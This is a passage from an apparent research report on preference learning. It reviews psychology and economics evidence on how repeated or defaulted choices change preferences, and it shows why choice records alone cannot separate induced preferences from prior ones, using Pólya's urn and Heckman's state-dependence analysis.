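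Vaidis and colleagues asked how the students had felt while writing. On a scale from 1 to 5, students who freely wrote the essay in favor rated themselves 2.61 for "conflicted", against 1.89 for the neutral essay, and they also felt somewhat more uncomfortable. Vaidis and colleagues take this as evidence against self-perception, which involves no such feelings. That conclusion seems hasty, because the feelings show that the essay was unpleasant to write but not that the unpleasantness changed anyone's mind. Among those who freely wrote in favor, the students who reported more conflict were less favorable to the increase afterward. Dissonance theorists can reply that a changed attitude had already relieved the discomfort by the time the students were asked about it, and the study was not designed to test this.

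Self-persuasion fits the main result more easily. Someone who spends five minutes thinking of reasons for higher fees may find a few of them convincing, whether or not the essay was voluntary. Janis and King tested this idea in 1954, before Festinger and Carlsmith's experiment. They had people argue for a particular estimate, such as how many movie theaters would still be open in three years. The speakers moved toward the estimate more than people who had not argued for it. If the same thing happened in the 39 laboratories, writing the essay changed what students believed about higher fees, which a strict definition would not count as a change in what they want. The replication can't confirm this because no group read someone else's arguments instead of writing their own.

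Students may also have adjusted their answers to suit the experimenter or the committee. The design reduced this risk by having students answer on a computer and by not letting the experimenter know which of the two essays a free participant was writing. But the students knew what they had just written, and they were asked their opinion immediately afterward. Half a point on a nine-point scale is small enough that politeness could account for some of it.

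### The dispute over perceived choice

Two groups of critics focused on the instructed students, who rated their freedom to decline at 4.44 on average, close to the middle of the scale. Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones argued that these students still felt moderately free and so may have experienced as much dissonance as the others. Pauer and colleagues reanalyzed the data and found that among students who argued for the increase, those who felt freer also became more favorable to it.

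Sleegers and colleagues, who had all taken part in the replication, replied that nine earlier studies had reported even higher perceived choice in their instructed groups, yet researchers had still taken those results as support for the theory. They also pointed out that Pauer and colleagues had found only a correlation. Students who strongly opposed higher fees may have both felt more pressure when writing the essay and been less likely to change their minds. In the neutral group the correlation was reversed, which dissonance theory doesn't obviously explain.

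How much the criticism matters depends on how felt freedom affects attitude change. If attitude change rises steadily with felt freedom, a difference of two points on the scale should have produced some effect, and it produced none. If felt freedom only has to pass a threshold, and the instructed students had already passed it, the experiment did not test whether choice matters. Sleegers and colleagues accept that researchers have never agreed on which account is right. The replication therefore leaves open whether people who feel truly forced would also change their minds.

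The critics' other suggestions are less convincing. One was that students blamed their discomfort on the COVID-19 pandemic, as others had once blamed a pill, but that should also have eliminated the difference from the neutral essay. Another was that a short, unrelated task at the start made the essay seem less important. Sleegers and colleagues answer that people are nearly always in the middle of something, so an effect this fragile would rarely occur outside a laboratory.

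They also question the older evidence. The 104 earlier studies averaged about 17 people per group, and none was preregistered. A study needs 86 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.43, a typical size in social psychology, and none of the earlier studies had that many. For essays written against one's own view, an effect size of 0.26 to 0.31 is a better guide than the older figures, the largest of which exceeded 1.5.

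### Defending a choice one did not make

Researchers can separate an act from the belief about it by misleading people about what they did. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013), in *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, showed 40 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For some pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph and asked why the participant had chosen it. Participants noticed only a third of the swaps, even counting those who said at the end that something had seemed odd. In the rest, they explained a choice they had not made, an effect called choice blindness.

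Participants then saw all the pairs again. They picked the same face as before 93 percent of the time when there had been no swap, and 57 percent of the time after a swap. On the Bradley–Terry scale, pooling all the pairs, the score difference in favor of the originally chosen face fell from about 2.63 to 0.27, a far larger shift than the 0.02 in the lottery experiment. When a second group did the task without rating the faces in between, the figures were 83 and 62 percent, a shift of about 1.1. When participants just held the rejected photograph for ten seconds, with no deception about who had picked it, they repeated their original choice 78 percent of the time, so extra exposure does not account for the result.

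Johansson and colleagues favor self-perception as the explanation. In related work, they measured people's pupils, which widen with surprise. The pupils widened when people noticed a swap but not when they missed one. This suggests that people who missed a swap felt no conflict that they needed to relieve. The researchers conclude that people's later choices changed because they believed they had chosen a face, not because they had actually chosen it.

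*Preference Change through Choice* (Johansson, Hall and Chater, 2011), an earlier chapter, describes a version with voters. Shortly before Sweden's 2010 election, researchers asked people in the street to fill in a questionnaire on twelve campaign issues. By sleight of hand they replaced the answers with a set that favored the opposing coalition, then asked the voters to explain some of the new answers. Voters noticed only about a fifth of the altered answers. When they restated their voting intention, 10 percent had switched from one coalition to the other and 22 percent had gone from firm support to undecided. They did so within minutes, so the experiment shows an immediate change but doesn't show how they voted.

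Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) followed people for longer in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*. In two experiments in Sweden, with 140 and 232 participants, people marked how far they agreed with political statements on a 100-millimeter line on a tablet. The tablet then displayed four of their answers, two of which it had moved to the other side of the midpoint. Half the participants only read out their position, and the other half also gave reasons for it. Everyone could correct the answers, and they corrected about half of the altered ones.

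A few minutes later, participants' answers on altered items had moved about 12 millimeters further toward the false position than their answers on unaltered items. A week later the difference was about 5 millimeters in the first experiment and 7 in the second. These figures are the most reliable because the tablet altered items at random. The initial shift looks much bigger among the alterations that people accepted, at about 21 millimeters, but people chose which ones to accept, and they mostly accepted those on items where they had been less confident to begin with.

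The same caution applies to the paper's other main finding. Among accepted alterations, giving reasons added about 10 millimeters to the immediate shift, which suggests that defending a position strengthens it. But participants who had to give reasons also corrected more of the alterations, so the ones they accepted may have concerned weaker opinions. Across all altered items, accepted or not, giving reasons made no significant difference in either experiment. People who talked for longer about a position they had accepted also did not shift further.

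These experiments suggest a risk with the meal assistant that does not depend on what the user actually did. Suppose that in May the app labels A "your favorite" because of 27 dinners that the user mostly just left unchanged. A user who believes the label may start choosing A because of it. Asking the user "What do you like about A?" might strengthen the effect, though the evidence for this is weaker.

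### Repeating an act for a misread reason

Ariely and Norton describe how such a belief could reinforce itself. When someone mistakes a passing influence for a settled taste and acts on it again, the new act looks like further evidence of the taste. They call this self-herding, because the person follows their own earlier behavior as they might follow a crowd.

In one auction experiment, participants first said whether they would buy a bottle of wine at a price taken from the last two digits of their social security number, and then bid. People with higher numbers bid more, although the digits had nothing to do with the wine. Participants still bid more for better bottles than for worse ones. One person's bids alone would therefore look like sensible, consistent preferences, and a reward model fitted to them would not show that their starting point was arbitrary.

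Ariely and Norton leave open what changes. People who once paid a lot for a wine may come to enjoy it more, or they may enjoy it as much as before but overestimate their enjoyment. Behavior alone can't distinguish the two, and people are poor judges of their own reasons. As experience accumulates, the memory of past acts may give way to knowledge of what the wine tastes like, or it may grow stronger because there are more acts to remember. After 30 dinners, the user's choices would follow the taste of A in the first case and the habit of ordering it in the second.

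### When payment lowers liking

Doing something can also make people like it less. Lepper, Greene and Nisbett (1973), in *Undermining Children's Intrinsic Interest with Extrinsic Reward*, studied nursery-school children who already enjoyed drawing with felt-tip markers. They promised some of the children a certificate for drawing, surprised others with the same certificate afterward, and gave the rest nothing. One to two weeks later, during free play with no reward on offer, the children who had drawn for a promised certificate spent about half as much time drawing with the markers as either of the other groups.

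Psychologists call this the overjustification effect, and self-perception can explain it. A child who drew to get a certificate can see the certificate as the reason, and may conclude that drawing was not much fun. The children who got the same certificate as a surprise could not have been drawing for it, so the reward alone was not the cause. In Festinger and Carlsmith's experiment, the larger payment prevented a rise in liking but did not reduce it, perhaps because the tasks were so dull that participants had little enjoyment to lose.

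If the meal assistant had promoted A in April with a discount instead of a default, the user might have ordered it on the same 27 evenings, concluded that they were ordering it for the discount, and picked A fewer than five times in ten after the discount ended. A test only for increased liking would miss this change.

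## Repeated behavior and habit formation

The children who drew for a promised certificate later drew less, but repeating an act can also have the opposite effect. Someone paid to go to the gym eight times, for example, may keep going after the payments stop. Researchers have tested this in the field by paying or prompting people to do something for a few weeks and then recording what they did afterward. A month of dinners under a default is more like these experiments than like a single choice between two posters, because the behavior is repeated.

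### Two meanings of "habit"

So far, this section has used "habit" in the psychological sense, in which a cue triggers an act whether or not the person likes the result. Economists use the word when past consumption raises the value of consuming more now. Acland and Levy (2015) point out in *Naiveté, Projection Bias, and Habit Formation in Gym Attendance* that in the standard economic model, the word applies whatever the cause. By that definition, a user has a habit if they have acquired a taste for A or have only learned that A keeps well for lunch.

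The two kinds of habit should respond differently to a change of setting. If the app moves A from the top of the screen to the bottom, a user who was reacting to the old screen should immediately start ordering it less often, while a user who has come to enjoy A should look for it. Acland and Levy cite a study that estimated cue-driven habits take between 18 and 254 days to form, depending on the person and the task, so 30 dinners might not be enough.

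Buyalskaya (2021) looked for habits in the psychologist's sense in two large datasets, one on gym visits and one on handwashing. The method uses machine learning to measure how well context predicts each person's behavior. Highly predictable behavior may be a habit, but it can also have other causes. For example, someone may go to the gym every Monday because they have no classes that day.

### A stock of past consumption

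The standard economic model comes from Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*. A person's utility, u(c, S), depends on current consumption c and on a stock S left over from past consumption. Becker and Murphy let time run continuously, but a month-by-month version is easier to follow. Each month a fraction d of the stock wears off, and the month's consumption adds to the rest:

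S′ = (1 − d)S + c

If d is 1, only last month matters. If d is small, dinners from long ago still count.

Whether more past consumption raises demand today depends first on u_cS, the amount by which an extra unit of stock raises the value of consuming one more unit now. For people who ignore the future, a positive u_cS is enough. People who look ahead also consider what today's consumption will do to the stock. A heavy smoker may crave the next cigarette more than a light smoker does, but it may also do the heavy smoker more harm. The term for this is u_SS, which is normally negative and measures how quickly the benefit of extra stock falls, or its harm grows, as the stock gets larger. Becker and Murphy show that, near a level of consumption that would otherwise stay constant, past use raises present demand if and only if

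(σ + 2d) × u_cS > −u_SS

where σ is the rate at which the person discounts the future. The left side is larger for impatient people and for stocks that wear off quickly, because in both cases the future consequences matter less.

Suppose u_cS is 0.4, u_SS is −0.3 and σ is 0.05. If d is 0.5, the left side is 1.05 × 0.4 = 0.42, which exceeds 0.3, so past use raises demand. If d is 0.2, the left side is 0.18, which is less than 0.3, so past use lowers demand even though it still makes each unit more attractive at the moment of consumption.

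### The dinners month by month

For the meal assistant, let c be the share of the month's dinners at which the user eats A, and suppose the user ignores the future. The score difference in favor of A grows with the stock:

r_A − r_B = 3.47 × (S − S₀)

Here S₀ is the stock in March, when the user picked A half the time. The value 3.47 is chosen so that the user picks A eight times in ten in May, as observed, assuming that only the default changed the user's taste.

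If d is 0.5, the March stock is 1.0, since half of it wears off every month and new dinners add 0.5. After April the stock is 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.9 = 1.4, an increase of 0.4. The score difference in May is therefore 3.47 × 0.4 = 1.39, which gives A a probability of 0.80. If d is 1, the stock rises from 0.5 to 0.9, also an increase of 0.4, so A's probability in May is the same. The two cases differ only from June onward.

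| Month | Share of A if d = 1 | Share of A if d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| March | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| April (default) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| May | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| June | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| July | 0.70 | 0.89 |
| August | 0.66 | 0.92 |

With d = 1, the habit slowly fades. With d = 0.5, it keeps growing even though the app has done nothing since April, and levels off with the user eating A about 96 percent of the time. If B had been the default in April instead, the user would have drifted to eating A about 4 percent of the time.

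Becker and Murphy call a starting point like this an unstable steady state. They use it to explain why few people consistently consume small amounts of cigarettes or cocaine, while many consume either none or a lot. A disturbance fades if one extra unit of stock raises consumption by less than d, and grows if it raises consumption by more. In the dinner example, one extra unit raises consumption by about 0.87 near the March level.

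The calculation assumes that every A dinner adds equally to the stock, whatever the reason for ordering it. Under self-perception theory, a dinner ordered for a discount would count for less. The calculation also assumes that the user ate every dinner ordered. If the user threw away some of the April salads, the stock is smaller than 27 orders would imply.

### Paid visits to the gym

*Incentives to Exercise* (Charness and Gneezy, 2009) reports two experiments with university students. In Chicago, all 120 participants received a handout on the benefits of exercise. A third had nothing more to do, a third received $25 for going to the gym once in the next week, and a third received the $25 and then another $100 for eight more visits over four weeks. In San Diego, Charness and Gneezy paid everyone the same $175 for attending three meetings, so extra income could not explain a difference between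 the groups. They required one group to visit the gym at least once in a month and another at least eight times. Card readers at the gym recorded the visits.

| Group | Visits per week before | Visits per week after |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago, no visits required | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Chicago, one visit | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Chicago, one visit and then eight more | 0.60 | 1.24 |
| San Diego, no visits required | 0.81 | 1.10 |
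| San Diego, one visit | 0.62 | 0.87 |
| San Diego, eight visits | 0.52 | 1.46 |

Gym attendance did not decline significantly in the seven weeks after the intervention in Chicago or the 13 weeks after it in San Diego. A first visit alone had little effect, so the students who made eight visits had gained more than familiarity with the gym.

The whole increase came from students who had previously gone less than once a week. In the San Diego eight-visit group, their average rose from 0.20 visits a week to 1.41, and about half of them became regulars. The average for the 11 students who were already regulars fell from 1.90 to 1.71. Charness and Gneezy suggest that the requirement may have weakened these students' own motivation, as the certificate did with the children, but so small a group is weak evidence. For the meal assistant, this difference suggests that a default may do more to make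 a habit of a dish the user rarely eats than of one the user already picks every other night.

Later gym studies have found weaker evidence that incentives form habits. Acland and Levy recruited 120 students and staff at Berkeley who said they did not exercise regularly. Everyone received $25 for one visit in the first week, and half were then offered $100 for going twice a week for four weeks. The offer added 1.45 visits a week while it lasted. Acland and Levy reported that an increase of 0.19 visits a week remained over the next two months, with no significant difference after the winter break. But *Comment on “Naiveté, Projection Bias, and Habit Formation in Gym Attendance”* (März 2019) found that the lasting effect rested on misreported estimates, and that the correct ones do not confirm that a habit formed. *Can Financial Incentives Help People Trying to Establish New Habits?*, a trial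 with 836 new gym members, also found no effect on visits after a modest incentive ended.

A month of paid exercise can therefore lead to lasting attendance, but nobody should count on it.

### Soap dispensers and phones

Hussam, Rabbani and colleagues (2022) studied handwashing in rural India using soap dispensers with a timed sensor. Some households received only a dispenser. Others also received reports on how often they used it, and some of these households could also earn tickets to exchange for goods (VoxDev, *Getting into the habit*). Both the reports and the tickets increased handwashing, and the effects persisted well after both had ended.

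The clearest measurement of how a change in behavior fades after payments end comes from *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021), which used an app to log screen time on the phones of about 2,000 American adults. A randomly chosen quarter of them could earn $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers over three weeks. They used these apps 56 minutes a day less than the control group while the payments lasted, 19 minutes less in the following three weeks, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that.

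Allcott and colleagues write the stock rule slightly differently, but rescaling their stock gives the rule above. Their estimates then imply that d is 0.70 per three-week period and that one extra unit of stock raises use by 0.34. The habit fades because 0.34 is well below 0.70. Each period the disturbance shrinks to 0.30 + 0.34 = 0.64 of its previous size, which would leave about 8 of the original 56 minutes in the next three weeks.

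These figures also allow a rough check on the dinner example, where the corresponding response was 0.87. If dinner habits were as strong as phone habits, a month at 90 percent would raise the user's share of A from 50 to about 63 percent in May. The score difference would be about 0.55 instead of 1.39. A tester who finds a jump to 80 percent should therefore look for other causes before attributing it all to habit. However, food habits may well differ from phone habits, and the dinner example covers a month while the phone figures cover three weeks.

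The stock model needs more testing. Allcott and colleagues solved for its parameters from the same three effects that it reproduces, so the good fit is no evidence for it. The model fits another part of the experiment less well. Allcott and colleagues gave some participants a tool for setting daily time limits, and this group used the apps 22 minutes a day less. In the model, that reduction should grow over time as the stock runs down, but it shrank slightly. Allcott and colleagues suggest that people may have lost some of their motivation to use the limits, or that habits respond differently to limits than to payments.

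Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) caution in *Digital addiction* that their data come from 2020 and that short videos in curated feeds have since become far more popular, which may have changed both the kind and the amount of addictive use.

### Do people plan their habits?

Becker and Murphy's theory assumes that people foresee how today's consumption will affect tomorrow's demand. Someone who will earn money for using a phone less next month should therefore start cutting back now to make next month easier. Hussam and colleagues found this kind of planning in households, which washed their hands more when they expected to be monitored later.

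Allcott and colleagues told the phone users about the payments three weeks in advance, and the users correctly predicted that the effect would outlast the payments. Yet their response in the second half of those three weeks was only about 12 percent of what the model predicts for people who fully take habit into account. They seem to have known about the habit but hardly planned for it.

Whether a habit is planned affects what a reward model can infer from a choice. A user who orders olives to acquire a taste for them does not yet like them much, but a model without a term for the future would score the orders as if the user already did.

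### What the experiments measured

The evidence for lasting change in these experiments consists of card swipes, sensor readings and screen time, which don't show whether people enjoyed the activity more or less after the intervention ended. Charness and Gneezy also weighed and measured their San Diego students and found modest improvements in weight and waist size in the eight-visit group. Better fitness might make exercise easier without making it more enjoyable.

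Allcott and colleagues asked people how they felt only at the end of the paid weeks. The paid group reported fewer signs of addiction and slightly higher well-being, mainly because they could concentrate better. They were no more likely than the control group to say that their phone made their life better. For the six weeks after the payments, when the habit became visible, the study has only screen-time logs.

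People can also use an app heavily without liking it much. The time-limit tool was optional, yet 78 percent of those who received it still had limits strict enough to constrain their use in the last weeks of the study. Allcott and colleagues estimate that people would use the apps 31 percent less if they had no self-control problems. A reward model fitted to screen time would count that extra use as wanted.

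Asking people to predict their own behavior is not a reliable substitute. Acland and Levy's participants predicted 2 to 5.5 times as many gym visits as they later made.

### Changed tastes or a changed stock

The economist Alfred Marshall thought that the more good music people hear, the stronger their taste for it is likely to become. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, describe the same listeners as having unchanged tastes. In their account, people want "music appreciation", which they produce from listening time and skill. Listening builds skill, so each hour yields more appreciation, and people therefore spend more of their time on music.

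Their account of heroin is more troubling for inferring liking from choices. The user wants euphoria, but each use makes later euphoria harder to produce. If the user is unwilling to give up much euphoria, heroin use rises while euphoria falls. A reward model trained on the doses would score heroin higher and higher as the user got less and less euphoria from it.

Stigler and Becker concede that their thesis cannot be proved directly and ask readers to judge it by how much it explains. One weakness is that an economist can explain almost any change in behavior by proposing another hidden skill, since nobody observes skills like music appreciation. Philosophers have worked out alternatives in which more can change. *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* compares a model where people only gain information, one where their prior beliefs can change too, and one where their fundamental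 desires can also change. Only the last allows the user to want something in May that they did not want in any sense in March.

The two views lead to different designs for a reward model. If tastes are stable, an engineer should fit a single function to all the months and include the stock among its inputs. The engineer would estimate the user's basic liking for A, the strength of the habit (3.47 in the example) and d, none of which changes from March to May. The engineer could then calculate the induced shift by running the stock rule twice, once with the actual April and once with the alternative. Stigler and Becker also hold that tastes differ little between people. An engineer who accepted this could pool data from many users and attribute most of the differences between them to their histories and circumstances.

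If experience forms the preferences themselves, the score itself changes. The engineer has to estimate one score for March, another for May, and a rule for how the first became the second. That rule could include events that a count of dinners leaves out, such as one bad meal that put the user off salad for good.

If only the number of past dinners matters, both designs reduce to the same equation and predict the same choices. The remaining disagreement is whether "the user's preference" refers to the fixed function or its current output.

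Neither design shows whether the habit has been good for the user. Allcott and colleagues include a separate term in their utility function for the direct effect of the stock on well-being, but they could not estimate it from people's choices. In a Bradley–Terry model, this is because choices depend only on the difference between the two dishes' scores. A month of A might leave the user feeling healthier whatever they eat next, or bored with dinner altogether. Either effect changes both scores by the same amount, so the user still picks A eight times in ten.

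## Why a record of choices cannot by itself separate induced from prior preferences

The stock model assumes that past dinners change later choices. An engineer who has only a record of choices would first have to show that this happens, which is impossible with some records, however long they are.

### Averaging over a change

Suppose a second user of the meal assistant picks A 30 percent of the time before a month of defaults and 70 percent of the time afterward. An engineer leaves out the default month and fits one Bradley–Terry model to equal numbers of dinners from before and after. The user picked A at half of these dinners, so the best-fitting score difference is zero. A zero difference describes someone who is indifferent between the dishes, but this user wasn't indifferent before or after the defaults.

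The result also depends on how much data comes from each period. With three times as many dinners from the later period, the pooled share of A is 60 percent and the score difference is 0.41, even though the user and their history are the same.

Adding a time index solves this part of the problem. Fitting the two periods separately gives score differences of −0.85 and 0.85, a shift of 1.69. The engineer can then tell that something changed, and roughly when, but not why. Warmer weather or a better recipe for A could have produced the same two numbers as the default did.

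Pooling different people hides their tastes in a similar way. If half the users consistently pick A 30 percent of the time and the other half pick it 70 percent of the time, a single model again gives a score difference of zero, but this time nobody's taste has changed.

### State dependence and heterogeneity

People who have done something before are usually more likely to do it again. Heckman (1981) distinguishes two explanations in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*. In state dependence, the earlier experience itself affects later behavior, so an otherwise identical person without that experience would now behave differently. In heterogeneity, people differ in lasting ways that the analyst does not observe, and past behavior predicts later behavior only because both reflect those differences.

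The question matters for policy. If being unemployed makes people more likely to be unemployed later, a short-term jobs program can have lasting benefits. If some people were simply more prone to unemployment all along, the benefits should end with the program.

Heckman illustrates the possibilities with four kinds of urn. Each person repeatedly draws a ball from their own urn and puts it back. In the dinner example, red means choosing A and black means choosing B.

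1. Everyone has the same mix of balls, and it never changes. A person's past draws say nothing about their next one.
2. People have different mixes, which never change. Past draws help to predict the next one because they reveal what is in the urn. This is heterogeneity.
3. Everyone starts with the same mix, but drawing a red ball adds more red balls. This is state dependence.
4. Everyone starts with the same mix, and after each draw some randomly chosen balls are replaced at random, whatever color the person drew. Past draws help to predict the next one, but less and less as time passes.

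Confusing induced with prior preferences can lead to large errors. Heckman studied the work histories of 198 married women aged 45 to 59, about 80 percent of whom had worked in either all three years of the study or none. In a model that left out lasting differences between the women, the estimated effect of recent work on current work was 1.46. Accounting for those differences reduced the estimate to 0.136, less than a tenth as large.

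State dependence also covers more than preference change, because an experience can alter prices and constraints as well as tastes. In a larger sample, Heckman attributed about half of the effect of past work to the higher wages that work experience brings. A woman might work more without liking work any better, just as a user might keep ordering A because the app has saved the spice level.

### Two populations with identical records

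In one version of the urn, known as Pólya's urn, state dependence and heterogeneity produce exactly the same records. Everyone starts with one red ball and one black ball. After each draw, the person puts the ball back and adds another of the same color.

The chance of drawing red, red, black is

1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12

and the chance of drawing red, black, red is

1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 = 1/12

The order never matters in this urn. Consider any sequence of n draws, k of them red. The urn holds 2 balls at the first draw, 3 at the second and n + 1 at the last, so the denominators are always 2, 3, …, n + 1. The first red draw has a numerator of 1, the second a numerator of 2, and so on up to k, no matter how many black draws come in between. The same reasoning applies to the n − k black draws. The chance of the whole sequence is therefore

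k! × (n − k)! / (n + 1)!

Now take a second population, in which nobody's urn ever changes. Each person has a fixed chance p of drawing red, and the values of p are spread evenly between 0 and 1. For a person with a given p, the chance of a particular sequence with k reds is p^k × (1 − p)^(n−k). Averaged over everyone, it is

∫₀¹ p^k (1 − p)^(n−k) dp = k! × (n − k)! / (n + 1)!

For two reds and one black, this is 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12, as before. The two formulas agree for every sequence of any length, so the two explanations give every possible record the same probability. This is called observational equivalence.

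An even spread of fixed chances matches an urn that starts with one ball of each color. *Some arithmetic properties of Pólya's urn* (2021) shows that an urn with other starting numbers matches a different beta distribution of fixed chances. The equivalence is an instance of Bruno de Finetti's general theorem that an endless sequence of yes-or-no outcomes can always be described as a mixture of fixed chances if it has the same probability in every order.

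Past choices also predict the next choice in the same way in both populations. After two red draws, a person in the first population has three red balls and one black, so the chance of another red is 3/4. In the second population, people who draw two reds tend to have a high p, and their average chance of drawing red again is (1/4) ÷ (1/3), which is also 3/4. A reward model would predict the next choice equally well in either population, so its accuracy can't show which one produced the data.

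The induced shift differs between the two populations. A 3/4 chance of choosing A corresponds to a score difference of ln 3, or about 1.10. All of that difference is induced in the first population, where this person started with a score difference of zero, and none of it is induced in the second, where the person's preference never changed.

Longer records don't help, because over many draws each person's share of red settles down, and in both populations the long-run shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Luck in the early draws largely determines a person's long-run share in the first population, while in the second it was fixed before the first draw.

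### Forcing a draw

An intervention can separate the two populations. Suppose an experimenter picks people at random and makes them draw red twice. In the first population, each urn then holds three red balls and one black, so the chance of red is 3/4. In the second, the forced draws neither change p nor reveal anything about it, so the average chance of red is still 1/2.

| Situation | Chance of red if draws add balls | Chance of red if chances are fixed |
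|---|---|---|
| First draw | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| After two reds drawn freely | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| After two forced reds | 3/4 | 1/2 |

*Do Finetti* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a more complicated urn in which an agent secretly swaps the drawn ball for a white one. The experimenter then adds another white ball, so the swap changes later draws. If a fixed hidden chance determined the colors instead, forcing one draw would not change the chances for the others.

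This test assumes that a forced act affects a person as much as a free one. If self-perception theory is right, forced dinners might have no effect even if freely chosen ones do. A positive result would establish state dependence, but not a change in liking.

Restricting the menu is another way to force a choice. Turansick (2024), in *Consumption Dependent Random Utility*, analyzes people who choose from one menu and then from another. If their next choice depends only on what they chose before, it should not matter which menu the earlier choice came from. In the urn example, someone who has freely chosen A over B once has a 2/3 chance of choosing A again in either population. Someone who ate A because nothing else was available has a 2/3 chance of choosing A over B next if dinners change tastes, but a 1/2 chance if tastes are fixed.

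A difference between the two menus would show that something other than the earlier choice matters, such as a lasting taste. It would not show that the earlier choice had no effect, because both could be at work. The comparison also requires menus that don't depend on people's tastes. An app that hides B from users who seem to dislike it would spoil it. (Turansick uses "state dependence" for the effect of outside conditions that change over time, which is almost the opposite of Heckman's meaning.)

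### How much a record can show under assumptions

Heckman argues that panel data, which follow the same people over time, can distinguish state dependence from heterogeneity. Pólya's urn is a special case, so it does not refute this. The order of draws does not matter in that urn, which *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* calls "a stroke of luck". Heckman acknowledges in a note that panel data can't separate the two explanations in that case. The third urn in the list is different because it adds balls only after a red draw.

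If that urn also starts with one ball of each color and gains one red ball after each red draw, the order does matter:

| Sequence | Pólya's urn | Balls added only after red | Fixed chances, spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, red, black | 1/12 | 1/12 | 1/12 |
| Red, black, red | 1/12 | 1/9 | 1/12 |
| Black, red, red | 1/12 | 1/6 | 1/12 |

If each person's chances are fixed, the three sequences must be equally common, however those chances are spread across people, because multiplication gives the same result in any order. With enough people, an analyst could therefore rule out fixed chances if the sequences were as unequal as in the middle column. This test would be useful for dinners if eating A builds a taste for A but eating B has no comparable effect.

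However, this conclusion holds only if nothing else changes over time. When only red draws add balls, the population's share of red rises from 1/2 on the first draw to 7/12 on the second. Warmer weather could produce a similar rise even if past dinners had no effect. *Stochastic Potential Choices and Outcomes* (2026) makes the general point that finding that order matters rules out stable tastes with independent choices, but does not show whether past choices had an effect, tastes drifted, or temporary influences lasted for several choices. Frick, Iijima and Strzalecki (2019), in *Dynamic Random Utility*, likewise note that behavior can appear to depend on history merely because past choices reveal a persistent taste.

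Torgovitsky (2019), in *Nonparametric Inference on State Dependence in Unemployment*, considers two potential outcomes for each person at each date, such as what they would order tonight if they had eaten A last night and what they would order if they had eaten B. The analyst sees only one of them. Torgovitsky proves that, without further assumptions, panel data can never reject the hypothesis that past outcomes have no effect on current ones. Nor can they reject the hypothesis that this effect, called state dependence, accounts for all the observed persistence.

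An extreme example shows the first result. Suppose everyone is born with a script that lists what they will order each evening. If 1/12 of people have the script red, red, black, another 1/9 have red, black, red, and so on, the population's records will match those of the urn that adds balls only after red, although no dinner affects any other. A person's schedule, moods and the weather can together have a similar effect, though literal scripts are unrealistic. Forced draws would still distinguish the two cases. After two forced reds, 75 percent of people with the changing urn would draw red next, compared with about 65 percent of people following scripts.

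Assumptions can make the data much more informative. Torgovitsky examined the employment records of high-school-educated American men from 2011 to 2013. If potential outcomes are stable over time in a certain sense, at least 30 to 40 percent of the persistence in unemployment over four months was due to state dependence. This lower bound doesn't require a particular formula for how people choose, but it holds only under the stability assumption, which would be doubtful for someone whose dinner preferences change with the seasons.

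Heckman's estimates rest on a different assumption, that past choices do not cause the unmeasured influences on later ones. This assumption is especially awkward for studying preferences, because a person's liking for A is unmeasured and the question is whether past choices cause it. Heckman warns that if the assumption is false, apparent persistence in the unmeasured influences may be state dependence. If eating A made some users like it more and others less, depending on how each dinner turned out, part of that change could show up as heterogeneity.

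Panel data can distinguish between fully specified explanations that predict different records, but this does not mean they can separate prior from induced preferences in general. Economists have built many estimators on the assumptions needed to specify such explanations, and whether to believe the results depends on how well those assumptions fit the case.

### Different rewards for the same behavior

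Even an analyst who knew that a preference had not changed might be unable to tell what it was. A user who orders A every night may love its taste, or may care only that it keeps well for lunch. Both rewards produce the same policy, a complete rule for what to do in each situation.

New circumstances can help distinguish these motives. If the restaurant changes the recipe so that A no longer keeps overnight, the user who wanted lunch should switch, but the user who loves the taste should not. In principle, observing someone who always chooses optimally in enough different environments can settle such questions. These observations can't determine the zero point or unit of the reward scale, but changing either doesn't change the order of preferences.

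This ambiguity can also make a stable preference look like a changed one. If the recipe changes in April and the user switches to B in May, a model that scores dishes by name will show a shift toward B, even though the user may have wanted a good lunch all along.

Planning creates a similar ambiguity. Turansick proves that if people's first choices don't vary with the menu they will face later, a record of choices cannot distinguish those who plan ahead from those who consider only the present. An order of olives would then look the same whether the user already liked them or only hoped to acquire the taste.

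### Preferences and rationality

Behavior depends on both what people want and how well they pursue it. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) call the second part a planner. A planner, which includes the person's biases and mistakes, turns a reward into behavior, so it plays the same role as a choice model. They prove that for any behavior and any reward, some planner would produce that behavior from that reward.

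For example, at least three explanations fit a user who orders A every night:

- The user likes A better and picks what they like.
- The user likes B better and always picks what they like least.
- The user has no preference and orders A automatically.

The second explanation is ridiculous, but it is consistent with the orders. Reversing both the reward and the planner always leaves behavior unchanged. Watching the user in more environments wouldn't help either, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

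Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations, as Occam's razor recommends, does not rule out the strange ones. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Once the behavior itself is described, "the user orders A regardless of what they want" takes a shorter program than a realistic account of someone's tastes, biases and lapses of attention. Reversing both the reward and the planner in the realistic account adds very little length, so simplicity hardly favors that account over its opposite.

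This part of the argument is less secure than the first, because program length depends on the programming language. A language could be designed to make the sensible explanation the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge this and claim the result only for "reasonable" languages, a term that nobody has defined satisfactorily.

They conclude that inferring preferences requires assumptions that observation cannot supply. People make such assumptions about each other all the time, and often agree on when someone is acting irrationally. Preference learning can therefore still work despite the theorem, but a tester has to state which assumptions about rationality the result depends on.

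A less extreme version of the problem matters for measuring induced preferences. The Bradley–Terry formula can include a factor β for how consistently a person picks the option they prefer:

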